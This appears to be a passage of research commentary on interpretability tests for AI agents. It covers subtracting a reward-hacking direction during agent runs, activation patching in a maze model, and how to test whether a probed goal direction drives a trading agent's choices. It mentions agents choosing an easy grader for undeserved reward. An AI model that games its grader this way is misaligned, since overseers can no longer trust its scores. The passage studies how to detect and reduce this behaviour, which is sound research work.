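Wilhelm and Kao subtracted a reward-hacking direction throughout their agents' runs. In selected settings, this lowered a score for undeserved reward by 0.8 to 2.2 points in the versions trained on mixtures, and the agents chose the easy grader less often. They report no comparison with a random direction, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the model. Steering a whole run also lets an early change in behaviour alter what the agent sees later. A cleaner test would hold the first 49 steps fixed, steer only at step 50, and look at the next action.

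A failed intervention is weak evidence against a probe. Arghal and colleagues moved either the agent or the goal in a small maze, so that a different move became correct, and copied activations from one version of the maze into the other. Copying at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens that described the altered squares, while copying at every layer always changed it. The probes could read the map from a single layer, but when only one layer was changed, the others still contained the original maze and apparently outweighed the change. A probe could likewise read an agent's goal at one layer even if changing the goal direction there had little effect on what the agent did.

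Even if a push along w changes the agent's trades, the direction may not have driven its earlier choices, because the push may work by making the agent write about profit. The test also has to take place late in a run, because a conversation can reverse the effect of steering. The most convincing result would be that a push no larger than the natural difference between the two goals moves the agent's next trade the same way at step 5 and step 50, in runs where the text of the goal stays the same.
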